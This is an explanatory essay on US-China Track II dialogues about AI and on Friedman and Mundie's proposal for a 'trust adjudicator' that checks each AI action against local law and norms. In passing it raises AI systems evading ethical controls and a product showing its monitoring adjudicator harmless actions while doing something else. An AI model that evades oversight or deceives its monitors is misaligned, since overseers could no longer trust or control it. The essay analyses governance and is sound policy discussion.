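# Track II Dialogue and a Global Roadmap for Aligning AI Systems with Different Societies' Laws and Norms

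## What Track II dialogue is and what the proposed roadmap would do

Track II dialogue is unofficial discussion between people from different countries, often countries on poor terms, about problems their governments also face. The participants are academics, scientists, company staff, retired officers and former officials, and none of them speaks for a government. People have used the label since the 1980s for private meetings on nuclear weapons, Northern Ireland and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, among other subjects. Since about 2019, Americans and Chinese have also held such meetings on artificial intelligence (AI). Some organisers and participants hope these talks can produce a roadmap, an agreed sequence of technical, legal and diplomatic steps for making AI systems respect the laws and norms of whichever society they operate in. Others who work on AI governance doubt that this is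 possible or think it is the wrong goal.

### Official and unofficial tracks

Track I means official talks between governments. For example, staff of the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met a Chinese delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Chinese side included the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. Ryan Hass, a Brookings Institution scholar who used to handle China policy in the White House, called the session "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to Thorbecke's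 *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). They have since restarted, at least according to official announcements. After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two countries would set up a China-US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

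*Topics for Track IIs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines Track II dialogue as non-governmental, informal and unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. Track 1.5 dialogue falls between Track II and official diplomacy. IAPS notes that these talks are still unofficial, but some government officials take part, usually in a private capacity.

The line between official and unofficial dialogue is blurred, particularly on the Chinese side. The Chinese state funds or directs many of the universities and institutes that send people to these meetings, so an American professor and a Chinese one may both attend as private experts but have quite different ties to their governments. Track 1.5 dialogues can be even closer to government, and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department co-hosts one of them.

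The term first appeared in print in 1981, in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article that William Davidson, a psychiatrist, and Joseph Montville, a US diplomat, wrote for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. They defined Track II loosely and rather hopefully as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that was open-minded, often altruistic, and based on the assumption that people in a conflict will respond to good will and reasonableness. In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), Montville added a more detailed definition from a 1987 essay. Under that definition, Track II should help official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without the pressure to bargain for advantage, but it was no substitute for Track I. Montville also wanted it to prepare public opinion, so that leaders could more safely take risks for peace, and to bring economic cooperation.

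Participants in today's AI dialogues still explore ideas quietly, but they have largely dropped the work on public opinion, which Montville already thought was the most neglected part of Track II. This probably matters little for talks about weapons. It could matter more for a plan that concerns social norms, because norms belong to whole populations and a few dozen experts can only report on them.

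### How a meeting works

A think tank or university usually convenes the talks, often with a partner institution in the other country. The longest-running example on AI is between Brookings, in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for it, and the teams meet in neutral countries. The organizers deliberately avoid government money so that the meetings can continue when official relations sour, and this dialogue continued through a change of US president and a pandemic.

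Details of what is said in Track II meetings are harder to find, but DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* gives an unusually full account of one series on military AI. Its American members include Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The US team met Pentagon officials to discuss its plans before the May 2024 session in Thailand, and expected to meet them again afterwards to review the outcome.

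According to a former senior US official in the group, the Chinese participants at first wanted to settle broad principles. The Americans responded with scenarios. In one tabletop exercise, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Blue-Land and Green-Land, kills a pilot from the other, and the country that owns the weapon insists that the algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly realized that nobody would believe this in a tense moment. A military could show that such a death was an accident only if it had already done a lot of work on safety standards and transparency. So the group went on to discuss testing and evaluation, and how a country might investigate an accident in a way its rival would trust.

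The two sides also spent a lot of time on vocabulary. Shanahan recalled that they had been talking past each other about lethal autonomous weapons, and didn't understand how their definitions differed until both sides had written them down.

Most of these meetings rely on some form of non-attribution. A common version is the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Brookings applies it to its Forum for Cooperation on AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist who took part in several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR story from that September, that under such rules people speak more candidly about sensitive matters and feel no need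 to reach a consensus that would become public. R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in the Brookings podcast that governments have "total deniability" about the outcome and can take up an idea or walk away from it.

The same secrecy makes the talks hard to assess from outside, because most of the people who can describe them also run or attend them. IAPS warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or reveal what their own side's systems can do. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information, but did not mind, reasoning that a report sent through intelligence channels would reach Beijing faster.

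The results of Track II dialogue are often private, such as a memo or a conversation in which a former official debriefs old colleagues. Sometimes the participants produce a reference document. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed the first six entries for a glossary of AI terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, without trying to agree on shared ones. The glossary came out in August 2024, and the teams updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The glossary was only one part of the teams' five years of work, but it gives some sense of the pace, and a roadmap covering law and social norms would need agreement on far more terms.

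Other dialogues end with a public statement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites two such statements, from Ditchley and Beijing. Both call for coordinated action against unacceptable risks such as misuse and loss of control.

### Alignment, law and norms

Alignment means deciding how an AI system should behave and getting it to behave that way, including in situations that nobody foresaw. Engineers train a modern AI model on an enormous body of text, then adjust it with further training on examples and ratings of its answers. Because they do not write its behaviour line by line, it can behave differently from how they wanted. The roadmap mainly addresses how a system should behave, proposing that it follow the laws and norms of the society it is working in. Getting it to do so would remain a hard engineering problem.

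Legal alignment differs from the usual way of regulating AI companies. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) to screen tenants in a country that forbids discrimination by religion. Under the usual approach, the government can make the agent's developer run tests, file reports and pay a fine if things go wrong, but the developer has to work out how to change the product. Legal alignment would apply the ban to the agent's conduct, so the agent would refuse to sort applicants by religion even if the landlord told it to. A government could do both, for instance by requiring companies to build agents that behave this way. Inspectors can learn a good deal about a company from its records, but to find out whether an agent obeys the law, they have to test what it does in a wide range of cases.

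The proposed roadmap covers both legal codes and norms, which are quite different targets for alignment. A legal code is the written law in force in a jurisdiction. Norms are shared expectations about conduct that are not part of written law. For example, an AI agent that paid an American restaurant bill without tipping would break no law, but its owner might be embarrassed to go back. In Japan, the same agent would do better not to tip.

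Law is much easier to work with than norms, because legislatures publish it and courts settle disputes about what it means. It has also settled many moral arguments already, and Diplomatic Courier's *Can AI Learn to Obey the Law* describes how it turns complicated debates about values into rules that people obey as law, whatever they privately think of a particular rule. *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (2025) goes further by proposing democratically made law as the proper target for alignment. The paper concedes that law reflects who has held power in a society and is an imperfect summary of what people value, but argues that no other source captures the values of the governed as democratically.

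That argument is awkward for a roadmap that has to include China. It relies on democracy, so it gives an American no obvious reason to accept that an AI system in Shanghai should follow Chinese law on, say, political speech. A supporter of the roadmap would need another reason, such as respect for sovereignty or the judgment that neither country will accept the other's rules. Norms raise another difficulty because they have no official text and people within one society disagree about them.

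### Where the roadmap idea comes from

The link between Track II talks and this goal seems to come from one news story. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that North American AI companies had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice, in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere took part, along with people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the newspaper that the main aim was to underline the risks and opportunities of AI models in use across the globe.

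ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, all major Chinese AI developers, did not attend the talks, and neither did Google DeepMind, though it received a briefing, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024). So the Chinese participants were mainly scholars and policy experts, without the biggest companies whose systems a roadmap would have to change.

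Accounts of the *Financial Times* story differ on how much governments backed the meetings. Firstpost writes that they had the "support" of White House, British and Chinese officials. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports only that the organisers briefed those officials beforehand, and Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, reports only that the White House knew of the plans. The weaker version is safer to rely on, and knowing about a private meeting without objecting to it does not commit a government to anything.

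One negotiator, whom the newspaper did not name, said that more talks were planned and would concentrate on scientific and technical proposals for aligning AI systems with the legal codes, norms and values of each society. Cohen summarizes this as "legal and cultural standards for each society", and Firstpost has a similar line without the reference to each society. Il Sole 24 Ore does not mention the plan. This is thin support for a large idea, since it comes from a single anonymous participant describing an intention, with no date or list of members.

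Neither the Shaikh Group nor any participant appears to have published a result from such talks in the nearly three years since. The talks may still have happened, since the results of private dialogues often go unpublished. But without a text to examine, anyone who wants to judge the proposal has to work out what it would involve.

At a minimum, a roadmap would need a technical method for giving an AI system the laws and norms of many societies and for telling it which ones apply to the task at hand. It would also need a legal way to resolve conflicts between two sets of rules, such as when a user in one country directs an agent to act in another. Governments would have to accept the arrangement and be able to verify that the other parties are keeping to it. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, has proposed one possible component, a "trust adjudicator" that would check every AI action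 against law and common norms before the system carried it out. Companies or standards bodies could adopt parts of the roadmap first, and none of it has to take the form of a treaty.

The idea seems attractive because Washington and Beijing would only have to agree that each may set the terms on its own territory and that AI systems should be able to comply, even if they disagree about free speech, religion or privacy. It also assumes that a few leading players should settle things first. One attendee at Geneva told the *Financial Times* that international standards on safety and alignment were impossible without agreement among "this set of actors", and that others would follow more easily once those actors agreed. Singer (2026), a Carnegie Endowment fellow who convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, similarly argues that the two countries will have to lay the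 foundation for everyone else in AI diplomacy generally.

### The dialogues now running

The Geneva meetings were part of a wider set of contacts, some of which are much better documented. The main ones are:

- Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy: Track II, since 2019, on AI in national security.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety: Track II among scientists, which the Safe AI Forum convenes and which has issued public statements on the gravest risks; Siddiqui et al. (2025) describe it as a complement to official diplomacy.
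- The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations: an American non-profit active in policy exchanges since 1972, with several Track II dialogues and plans to take up AI at its next meeting.
- The Asia Society and the Communist Party's International Department: Track 1.5, since 2023, with about 40 people at the third round in Beijing in August 2026, where AI came up alongside trade and political trust, as Global Times (2026) reported.

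Judging by their stated subjects, none of these is pursuing the plan the Geneva negotiator described. The first two deal with military use and severe risk, and the others cover the whole relationship.

Concordia AI, which tracks AI safety work in China, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, a figure that Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cited in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists eight since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety and governance of the most advanced models. The two figures may not be strictly comparable. The 2024 count explicitly includes Track 1.5 dialogues. Thorbecke, who also gives a dozen, includes them too but starts from 2023. The number has probably grown, but it is unclear by how much.

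### Four positions

Supporters of a shared roadmap want countries to agree on steps for getting AI systems to follow the laws and norms of each society they operate in. Others would limit agreement to a few dangers that every country fears. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, for example, MacCarthy and Schonander set aside global regulation and propose technical exchanges on cyberattacks, biological and nuclear misuse, and unreliable systems. A third group would let each country govern AI on its own territory, with no common framework. A fourth would have public bodies open to all countries write the rules, and looks to forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026.

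## The case for a shared roadmap built on each country's own laws

The fullest public argument for a shared roadmap is Thomas Friedman's *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a New York Times column from September 2025. Friedman proposed that the two countries put a common mechanism inside AI systems to hold each system to the law of the place where it operates. Friedman, who writes about foreign affairs, credits much of the thinking to Craig Mundie, who used to run research and strategy at Microsoft and was taking part in a dialogue on AI between American and Chinese experts. Friedman does not name the dialogue, and there is no public sign that it was connected to the Shaikh Group's meetings in Geneva.

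Part of the idea goes back to *Genesis* (2024), a book Mundie wrote with former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2024), they argue that no culture should expect to dictate the morality of the machines on which another culture relies. Machines would therefore have to learn different legal, moral and religious rules for each country, and ideally for each user. The three expected the engineering to be easier than the ethics, because they did not think good and evil were self-evident.

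### The argument from trade

Friedman predicts that AI will be in almost everything people buy, including cars, glasses, toasters and pacemakers. These products will stay online, collecting data and adjusting how they work. Buyers will have no easy way to judge them, because makers can change how they behave by updating their software after the sale. Friedman thinks Americans and Chinese will then refuse to buy each other's goods. In March 2025 he told a group of economists in Beijing about a nightmare set in 2030, in which trade between the two countries had shrunk to American soybeans and Chinese soy sauce.

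Friedman cites TikTok as a precedent. In August 2020 Donald Trump signed an executive order against the Chinese-owned video app because it collected users' locations and their browsing and search histories, which Beijing might obtain. Friedman expects the same worry about jet engines, power grids and artificial hips. In an interview with Starling Insights, Mundie calls this the TikTok or Huawei problem "on steroids" and warns that a country that can only ban what it distrusts will end up in autarky, cutting itself off and trying to make everything at home. He described a similar choice to Business Insider, between shared "architectures of trust" and a world of walled-off systems.

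TikTok is a slightly odd precedent, because Americans kept using the app in huge numbers while their government tried to force a sale. Officials also restrict foreign technology to protect their own industries or hold back a rival, and they would still have those motives if every Chinese product obeyed American law perfectly. So the trade argument is strongest for goods where fear of what the product might do is the main obstacle to buying it.

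The next step in the argument is that neither power will adopt the other's laws. *Genesis* reaches this conclusion on moral grounds, while Friedman says that asking either country to do so would never work. If the two countries still want to trade, each product has to follow the rules of the country where people use it. Companies already do this with ordinary goods. Japanese carmakers put the steering wheel on the left for American drivers, and the two countries don't need to agree on which side is better.

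But Japan and the United States traded cars without a joint ethical framework, so it is fair to ask why AI would require one. In a later column, *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, Friedman quotes Eric Beinhocker, who directs an economics institute at Oxford, as saying that good regulation creates trust and that trust grows markets. Beinhocker's examples, airlines and medicines, support the case for regulation, but they offer less support for the claim that two rival powers must regulate together. Americans take imported medicines largely because an American regulator has approved them.

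The best answer is probably that a pill stays the same after approval, while an AI product may keep learning and its maker may update it from abroad every week. A regulator who tested the product once would therefore know little about what it does a year later. The regulator would want a check that runs constantly inside the product, and foreign makers would have to design their products to accept it.

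### How the trust adjudicator would work

Mundie's trust adjudicator is a check of this kind. Friedman compares it to a referee inside each AI system, separate from the part that decides what to do. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The AI system proposes an action, either on its own initiative or because a person told it to.
2. The adjudicator compares the action with written law, and refuses it if the law forbids it.
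3. If no written law covers the case, the adjudicator turns to "doxa", a Greek word that Mundie uses for beliefs about right and wrong that a community holds in common, such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life.
4. The system carries out the action only if the adjudicator permits it.

The adjudicator would be an AI. Mundie's first principle is that only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow to supervise machines that act in fractions of a second. In *AI Will Transform the World*, a podcast interview with Thoman, he also argues that the results will be bad if each developer chooses its own rules, so society has to impose them. He thinks engineers could build special AI systems and tune them narrowly to protect people. He also thinks AI is better than humans at complicated problems like reconciling the rules of many societies.

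Friedman does not make clear how much law the adjudicator would enforce. His examples of each nation's "basic laws" are those against theft, murder, fraud and identity theft, which every major economy prohibits. But he also wants any AI to follow the rules of its host country, which would include privacy, speech, tax and all other law. Countries could agree much more easily on an adjudicator limited to the basic crimes, depending on how far their legal codes overlap. Such an adjudicator would do little for trade, however, because Americans worry about where an imported toaster sends its data, and American and Chinese rules on data differ. The trade argument therefore requires an adjudicator that enforces each country's full law.

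The meaning of doxa is similarly unclear. Friedman describes it as a set of universal principles that have long guided societies everywhere. The summary of Mundie (2025) in *An Interview with Craig Mundie* defines it as "cultural norms" and lists it after positive law (the law that a state has enacted) and natural law (principles that supposedly hold for all people). If doxa is universal, adjudicators in Osaka and Ohio would fall back on the same principles, which wouldn't cover local customs such as tipping. The roadmap would then cover each society's laws but only the norms that all societies share. If doxa is cultural, the adjudicator needs a different set of norms for each country, which is closer to what *Genesis* proposed, and somebody has to write down what people in each country believe.

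The adjudicator would also have to distinguish between conduct the law does not address and conduct it permits. People are generally free to do whatever the law does not forbid, and legislatures often choose not to regulate something. An adjudicator that consulted doxa whenever it found a gap in the law would sometimes stop people from doing things their country had chosen to allow.

It is also unclear who would oversee the adjudicator. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie warned in *Genesis*, according to The Washington Times, against relying on machines to control themselves. A separate adjudicator is better than trusting the main system to behave, but someone has to train the adjudicator too, and it can go wrong in some of the same ways. Friedman concedes that the whole project may be impossible, partly because the machines may already be getting capable enough to evade ethical controls.

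### A Chinese hip in an American patient

Friedman's main example is a "smart hip". An American breaks a hip, and the surgeon says the best replacement in the world is a Chinese one with Chinese AI inside. It constantly learns about the patient's body and uses the data to improve their movements in real time. Friedman would refuse it unless China and the United States had agreed on a common ethical design for such devices. He stops there, but the example is worth extending because the adjudicator does better in some situations than in others.

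Suppose first that the hip is about to send a month of walking data to its maker's server in China, and that American law forbids the transfer. The adjudicator finds the rule and blocks the transmission. Chinese law allows the transfer, but American law applies because the patient is in America. This is the TikTok worry in a new form, and the proposal handles it well as long as the adjudicator can see what the hip is sending.

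Suppose the patient starts down a flight of stairs and the hip requests approval to stiffen the joint. The request is uncontroversial, but the adjudicator has to approve it before the foot lands. An adjudicator that reasoned about law and ethics at every step would be dangerously slow. The designers would probably clear whole classes of movement in advance and save the full check for unusual actions, so someone would have to decide beforehand what counts as unusual.

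Written law might not cover everything the hip does. Its phone app could propose telling a nervous patient that a paid upgrade would make the joint feel safer, a claim that is barely true. If no statute applies, the adjudicator consults doxa and might reject the message as unfair. The manufacturer could reasonably object that human salespeople routinely say such things.

Travel is a harder case. If the patient flies to Shanghai, the host-country rule puts the hip under Chinese law, including any law that requires companies to give data to the authorities. The same transfer that the adjudicator blocked in Ohio might then go through in China, even though the patient accepted the implant under American rules. The two countries could agree that an implant stays under the law of the place where the surgeon fitted it, but American law would then apply on Chinese territory, which the proposal was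 meant to avoid.

An adjudicator that only vets proposed actions also misses failures to act, such as the hip detecting a crack in itself and doing nothing. Friedman does not discuss this, but a working version would need to monitor the device's condition as well as its decisions.

### The fables experiment

Mundie and a few collaborators have tried once to teach a machine something like doxa. Friedman reports that about six months before his column, so around March 2025, they trained a large language model (an AI system that learns from text and produces it) on 200 fables from two countries to teach it some rudimentary moral reasoning. They thought that a fable packs a complicated truth into a short, memorable story, and that a machine might learn from it as a small child does before knowing anything about law. Friedman says he learned not to lie from the story of George Washington and the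 cherry tree. Mundie told him the experiment was small but showed promise.

Mundie and his colleagues do not appear to have published a paper, the fables or any test results. Friedman does not name the two countries, the model or the training method, or explain what "promise" meant.

The missing details matter. Most large language models have already been trained on thousands of fables and a lot of discussion of what they mean, so they are unlike a child who knows nothing. To learn whether the 200 stories had any effect, the team would have to test the model on the same moral problems before and after the training. For a roadmap that respects different societies, it would also help to train a separate copy on each country's fables, then see whether the two copies gave different answers and whether people in each country preferred their own. If the team instead mixed all 200 together, it could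 show at most that a model can learn some morals common to both countries' stories. Either way, recognising the moral of a story is very different from blocking a harmful action in a device that someone wants to misuse.

### Three working groups and a trading zone

Mundie wants the United States and China to organise the work through three standing groups, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear arms control. The technical group would work out how to apply the trust evaluation across different AI models and platforms. The legal group would draft the rules for adopting it within and between countries. The diplomatic group would seek reciprocal commitments from other countries and devise ways for members to protect themselves from those that refused.

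This is the closest public version of the roadmap that the Geneva negotiator described, though Friedman gives no order or dates for the steps. The groups would in practice have to work together. Before lawyers can draft a rule that every product must pass the adjudicator's check, they need to know from engineers what the check can detect. The engineers can't build it until the lawyers tell them whether "law" means a dozen basic crimes or the whole statute book.

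Friedman acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with arms control. A few governments owned all the nuclear weapons, so two of them could negotiate limits and expect them to hold, whereas private companies build AI and release some of it for anyone to use. Yet his outline of the three groups leaves the companies out.

Other countries could join if they complied with the founders' principles. The founders would announce a "zone of trusted AI", and anyone who wanted to trade with it or connect to its systems would have to meet those principles. This is attractive because countries would comply largely to get access to the two largest economies. A country could stay out, but its manufacturers would lose their best customers.

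New members would presumably keep their own laws, as the founders do, but they would have to accept a design, and possibly a list of universal principles, that Americans and Chinese had written. Friedman also speaks of extending "a system of values" to countries that follow the same rules and restricting access for the rest, which fits poorly with the idea that every country's laws count equally. If a country's written law permitted something cruel, the adjudicator would find no prohibition there. The founders would then have to choose between respecting that law and defending the zone's values, and Friedman does not settle which would take priority.

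### Why supporters would start with unofficial experts

Friedman addresses his proposal to the US and Chinese governments and does not argue that unofficial experts should go first. That argument comes mostly from people who take part in the dialogues.

One reason is that the two governments do not trust each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman, the former US official in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Putting a shared component inside each other's products would require far more trust than most agreements do. Private experts can find out whether the common interest is large enough to be worth pursuing before either government has to rely on the other.

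They can also explore designs before governments have fixed their positions. Friedman imagines a critic telling him that Democrats and Republicans are competing to denounce Beijing, and he does not deny it. An American official who suggested putting jointly designed software into medical implants would face political attacks. A retired executive can suggest it at a private meeting, listen to the objections and drop it without any government having made or rejected a concession. Joseph Montville wanted Track II to have this freedom from bargaining.

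Supporters also have reason to begin outside government because companies would have to build whatever the roadmap calls for. In the podcast episode *Co-Evolution with AI: Industry First, Regulators Later*, Faggella and Mundie discuss how governance could grow from the bottom up, through commercial pressure and cooperation between companies in different countries. This plan differs somewhat from Track II. Companies know what their systems can do, but they also have products to sell, and the biggest Chinese developers stayed away from the Geneva meetings.

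Mundie also told Friedman that he often senses the Chinese are far more worried about AI's dangers than many people in American industry or government. This is one man's impression of people who chose to attend such talks, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks. But it suggests that an American who proposed a joint design would get a hearing.

An unofficial group could test the idea cheaply. Lawyers and engineers from each country could write down what the adjudicator should do in fifty situations involving the smart hip, then compare their answers. The military AI talks in Thailand similarly used two invented countries to find out where the participants disagreed. If the answers differed on the first ten cases, everyone would know before any government had spent money or risked its prestige.

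### Who would build it

A shared component seems to require joint development, and Friedman describes the adjudicator as part of systems that the United States, China and other willing countries "would build together". But the adjudicator would have access to every action a device proposed and could block any of them. Whoever wrote its code would have a very good way to spy on the other country and switch off its machines. Neither the Pentagon nor Beijing would want the other country's engineers working on it, and two countries that trusted each other enough to allow that would hardly need the adjudicator.

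The best reply is that the countries could share a specification and build their adjudicators separately. The technical group would agree on how an AI system must present a proposed action, what answers an adjudicator can return, and which tests it has to pass. Each country would then write its own adjudicator. The Chinese hip would be made with a standard interface, and in America it would connect to an American adjudicator loaded with American law, so the patient would not have to trust Chinese code to police the hip's own Chinese code.

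Industry offers a partial model. In February 2026, Brad Smith of Microsoft announced the Trusted Tech Alliance, in which 16 companies from 11 countries commit to shared principles and independent assessments, according to GZERO Media (2026). The companies did not have to merge their engineering teams. But principles are much easier to share than a component with a veto, so the alliance shows only that companies from several countries will accept outside checks on a common basis.

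The reply makes the proposal more plausible but also more modest. If each country builds its own adjudicator and fills it with its own law, each keeps most of the authority, and the roadmap is reduced to a common interface and set of tests. That is close to leaving the rules to each country. It also leaves one serious gap, because the maker of the hip could design it to show the adjudicator harmless actions while doing something else. The proposal depends on whether outsiders could detect this, which is a technical question about verification.

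### What changed in 2026

Friedman and Mundie asked for less in 2026. Friedman's New York Times column *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (May 2026), written before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, is about new AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had limited access to their models because they were so good at this. Mundie argued that the two countries should come together "if only on this narrow issue", because a small group of criminals or terrorists with such a model could damage both economies. Friedman also wanted the two governments to work with companies, which his three working groups had left out, and he named seven: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. The column does not mention the trust adjudicator or doxa.

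This is in tension with what Mundie told Thoman, which was that addressing threats piecemeal would be inadequate and that a coalition of countries needed a whole architecture of trust. The change may simply reflect urgency. It may also reflect a limit of the adjudicator, which suits products that companies sell openly and want customers to trust, but which a hacker with a leaked model and no customers would not install.

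By September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington, Friedman had divided the work into two stages. The United States and China should first defend water systems, power grids and the internet together. Then, with their AI companies, they should draw up a long-term plan that includes "internal AI guardrails" against catastrophic cyber, biological, nuclear or financial harm. These guardrails somewhat resemble the adjudicator, but they are meant to prevent disasters, and he does not propose that they enforce each host country's law. He also wrote that such deep collaboration "would take a miracle".

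Friedman still holds the premise about trade. In a 2026 talk in Kyiv, reported by NV's *Дикий, дикий світ*, he predicted AI in everything from toasters to artificial joints. But his immediate request had moved towards joint defence against a few dangers. After Xi's visit, China's Foreign Ministry announced even more limited measures, an AI dialogue and incident channel.

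## The case for agreeing only on a few common dangers

By 2026 Friedman was asking for roughly what some other American experts had wanted since at least 2024. They think the United States and China should discuss a short list of severe risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let each country decide what AI systems may say and whose data they may use. The two countries would not have to define doxa or agree on a component for Chinese hip implants. The argument is mainly about what would make the talks fail, and partly about which dangers matter most.

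### Why keep the list short

Graham Webster and Ryan Hass made an early version of the case in 2024, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They complained that "AI" had no specific meaning in many US-China discussions and could refer to self-driving cars, face-swapping apps, ChatGPT or a robot apocalypse. The two governments did not clearly agree on the problem either. When Biden and Xi announced an AI channel in November 2023, the White House described it as a way to address the risks of advanced AI, while China's state news agency reported only that there would be a dialogue.

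Webster and Hass wanted officials to pick a few problems on which they could make progress. They suggested military uses of AI, standards for sharing sensitive data on matters like disease and climate, and compatible ways to label AI-generated content. Of these, only the military item concerns a severe danger. They also advised avoiding two subjects. The first was US export controls on advanced AI chips, which China objects to but the Biden administration was not going to negotiate over. The second was China's use of machine learning for domestic surveillance, which American officials object to. Webster and Hass thought that condemning it in these talks, "however justified", would lead nowhere.

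Webster and Hass would have American negotiators leave out surveillance, which conflicts with the roadmap. Surveillance powers are part of a country's legal code, so an AI system that follows Chinese law in China may have to assist with surveillance. Under Friedman's 2025 plan, Americans would help design the mechanism that holds the system to that law.

MacCarthy and Schonander want even less. In July 2026 they argued that the new official dialogue should not be a negotiation at all. Technical experts from each government would meet regularly and describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks, and neither side would give anything up in return. They would keep three subjects off the agenda:

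- Export controls on chips.
- China's support for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Beijing would see American pressure on this as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and Washington encourages open models at home.
- Chinese access to the best American models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software flaws, to selected organisations so that they could defend themselves. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

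MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the parties to aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". Their list of technical topics includes alignment, but they use the word to mean getting a model to do what its users intend. A supporter of the roadmap would want more, because a model that complies with the law sometimes has to refuse a user's request.

MacCarthy and Schonander cite as a precedent the joint affirmation by Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They say the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce this. Each government already wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, so neither depended on the other's promise.

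In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) generalises this into "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to make the most important decisions internally, acting on AI risks for its own security whatever the other does. Talks would help each side improve its testing and safeguards and see what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders will assume that their rival has dropped all caution to win. Sheehan thinks official talks could serve both purposes, with Track II dialogues taking the less sensitive topics.

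Sheehan does not think this requires trust. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans can't just believe them. But he thinks a technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. This seems right, but a government can understand a danger very well and run the risk anyway, and Sheehan accepts that understanding does not guarantee action.

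Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, also want the two countries to develop "a shared understanding of risk" and best practices for reducing it, a passage MacCarthy and Schonander quote with approval. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with testing. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, but neither country has settled tests for AI models, which can also change after release. He therefore thinks common baselines would be useful even if each country ran its own tests. Under his proposal, the two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data, nor the specialist biological knowledge that would make a model more dangerous.

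All of these writers reject a trade of chips for safety, in which Washington would relax export controls and Beijing would promise to be more careful. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe is a long and difficult research problem, and that a government that works on it only as a concession will probably do it badly.

### Whether the two sides fear the same things

A short list works only if both countries would include the same dangers, and there is decent evidence that they would. MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collects statements by Chinese officials in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One official wanted humanity to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in China similarly calls for AI to always remain under human control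 and mentions threats to critical infrastructure.

Official statements are easy to make. Singer's stronger evidence is that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's.

But Chinese leaders seem to want the talks to cover more than extreme risks. MIRI quotes Premier Li Qiang, who in July 2025 called for a "global AI governance framework" with broad consensus as soon as possible. The 2026 conference statement covers AI education and workers' rights as well as security. So Americans who propose a short list can expect agreement on most of the items and some resistance to excluding other topics.

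### What the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed

The most developed list of common dangers comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of scientists' meetings that the Safe AI Forum convenes. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua started the dialogues. The forum takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS. The participants have met five times and issued a joint statement each time.

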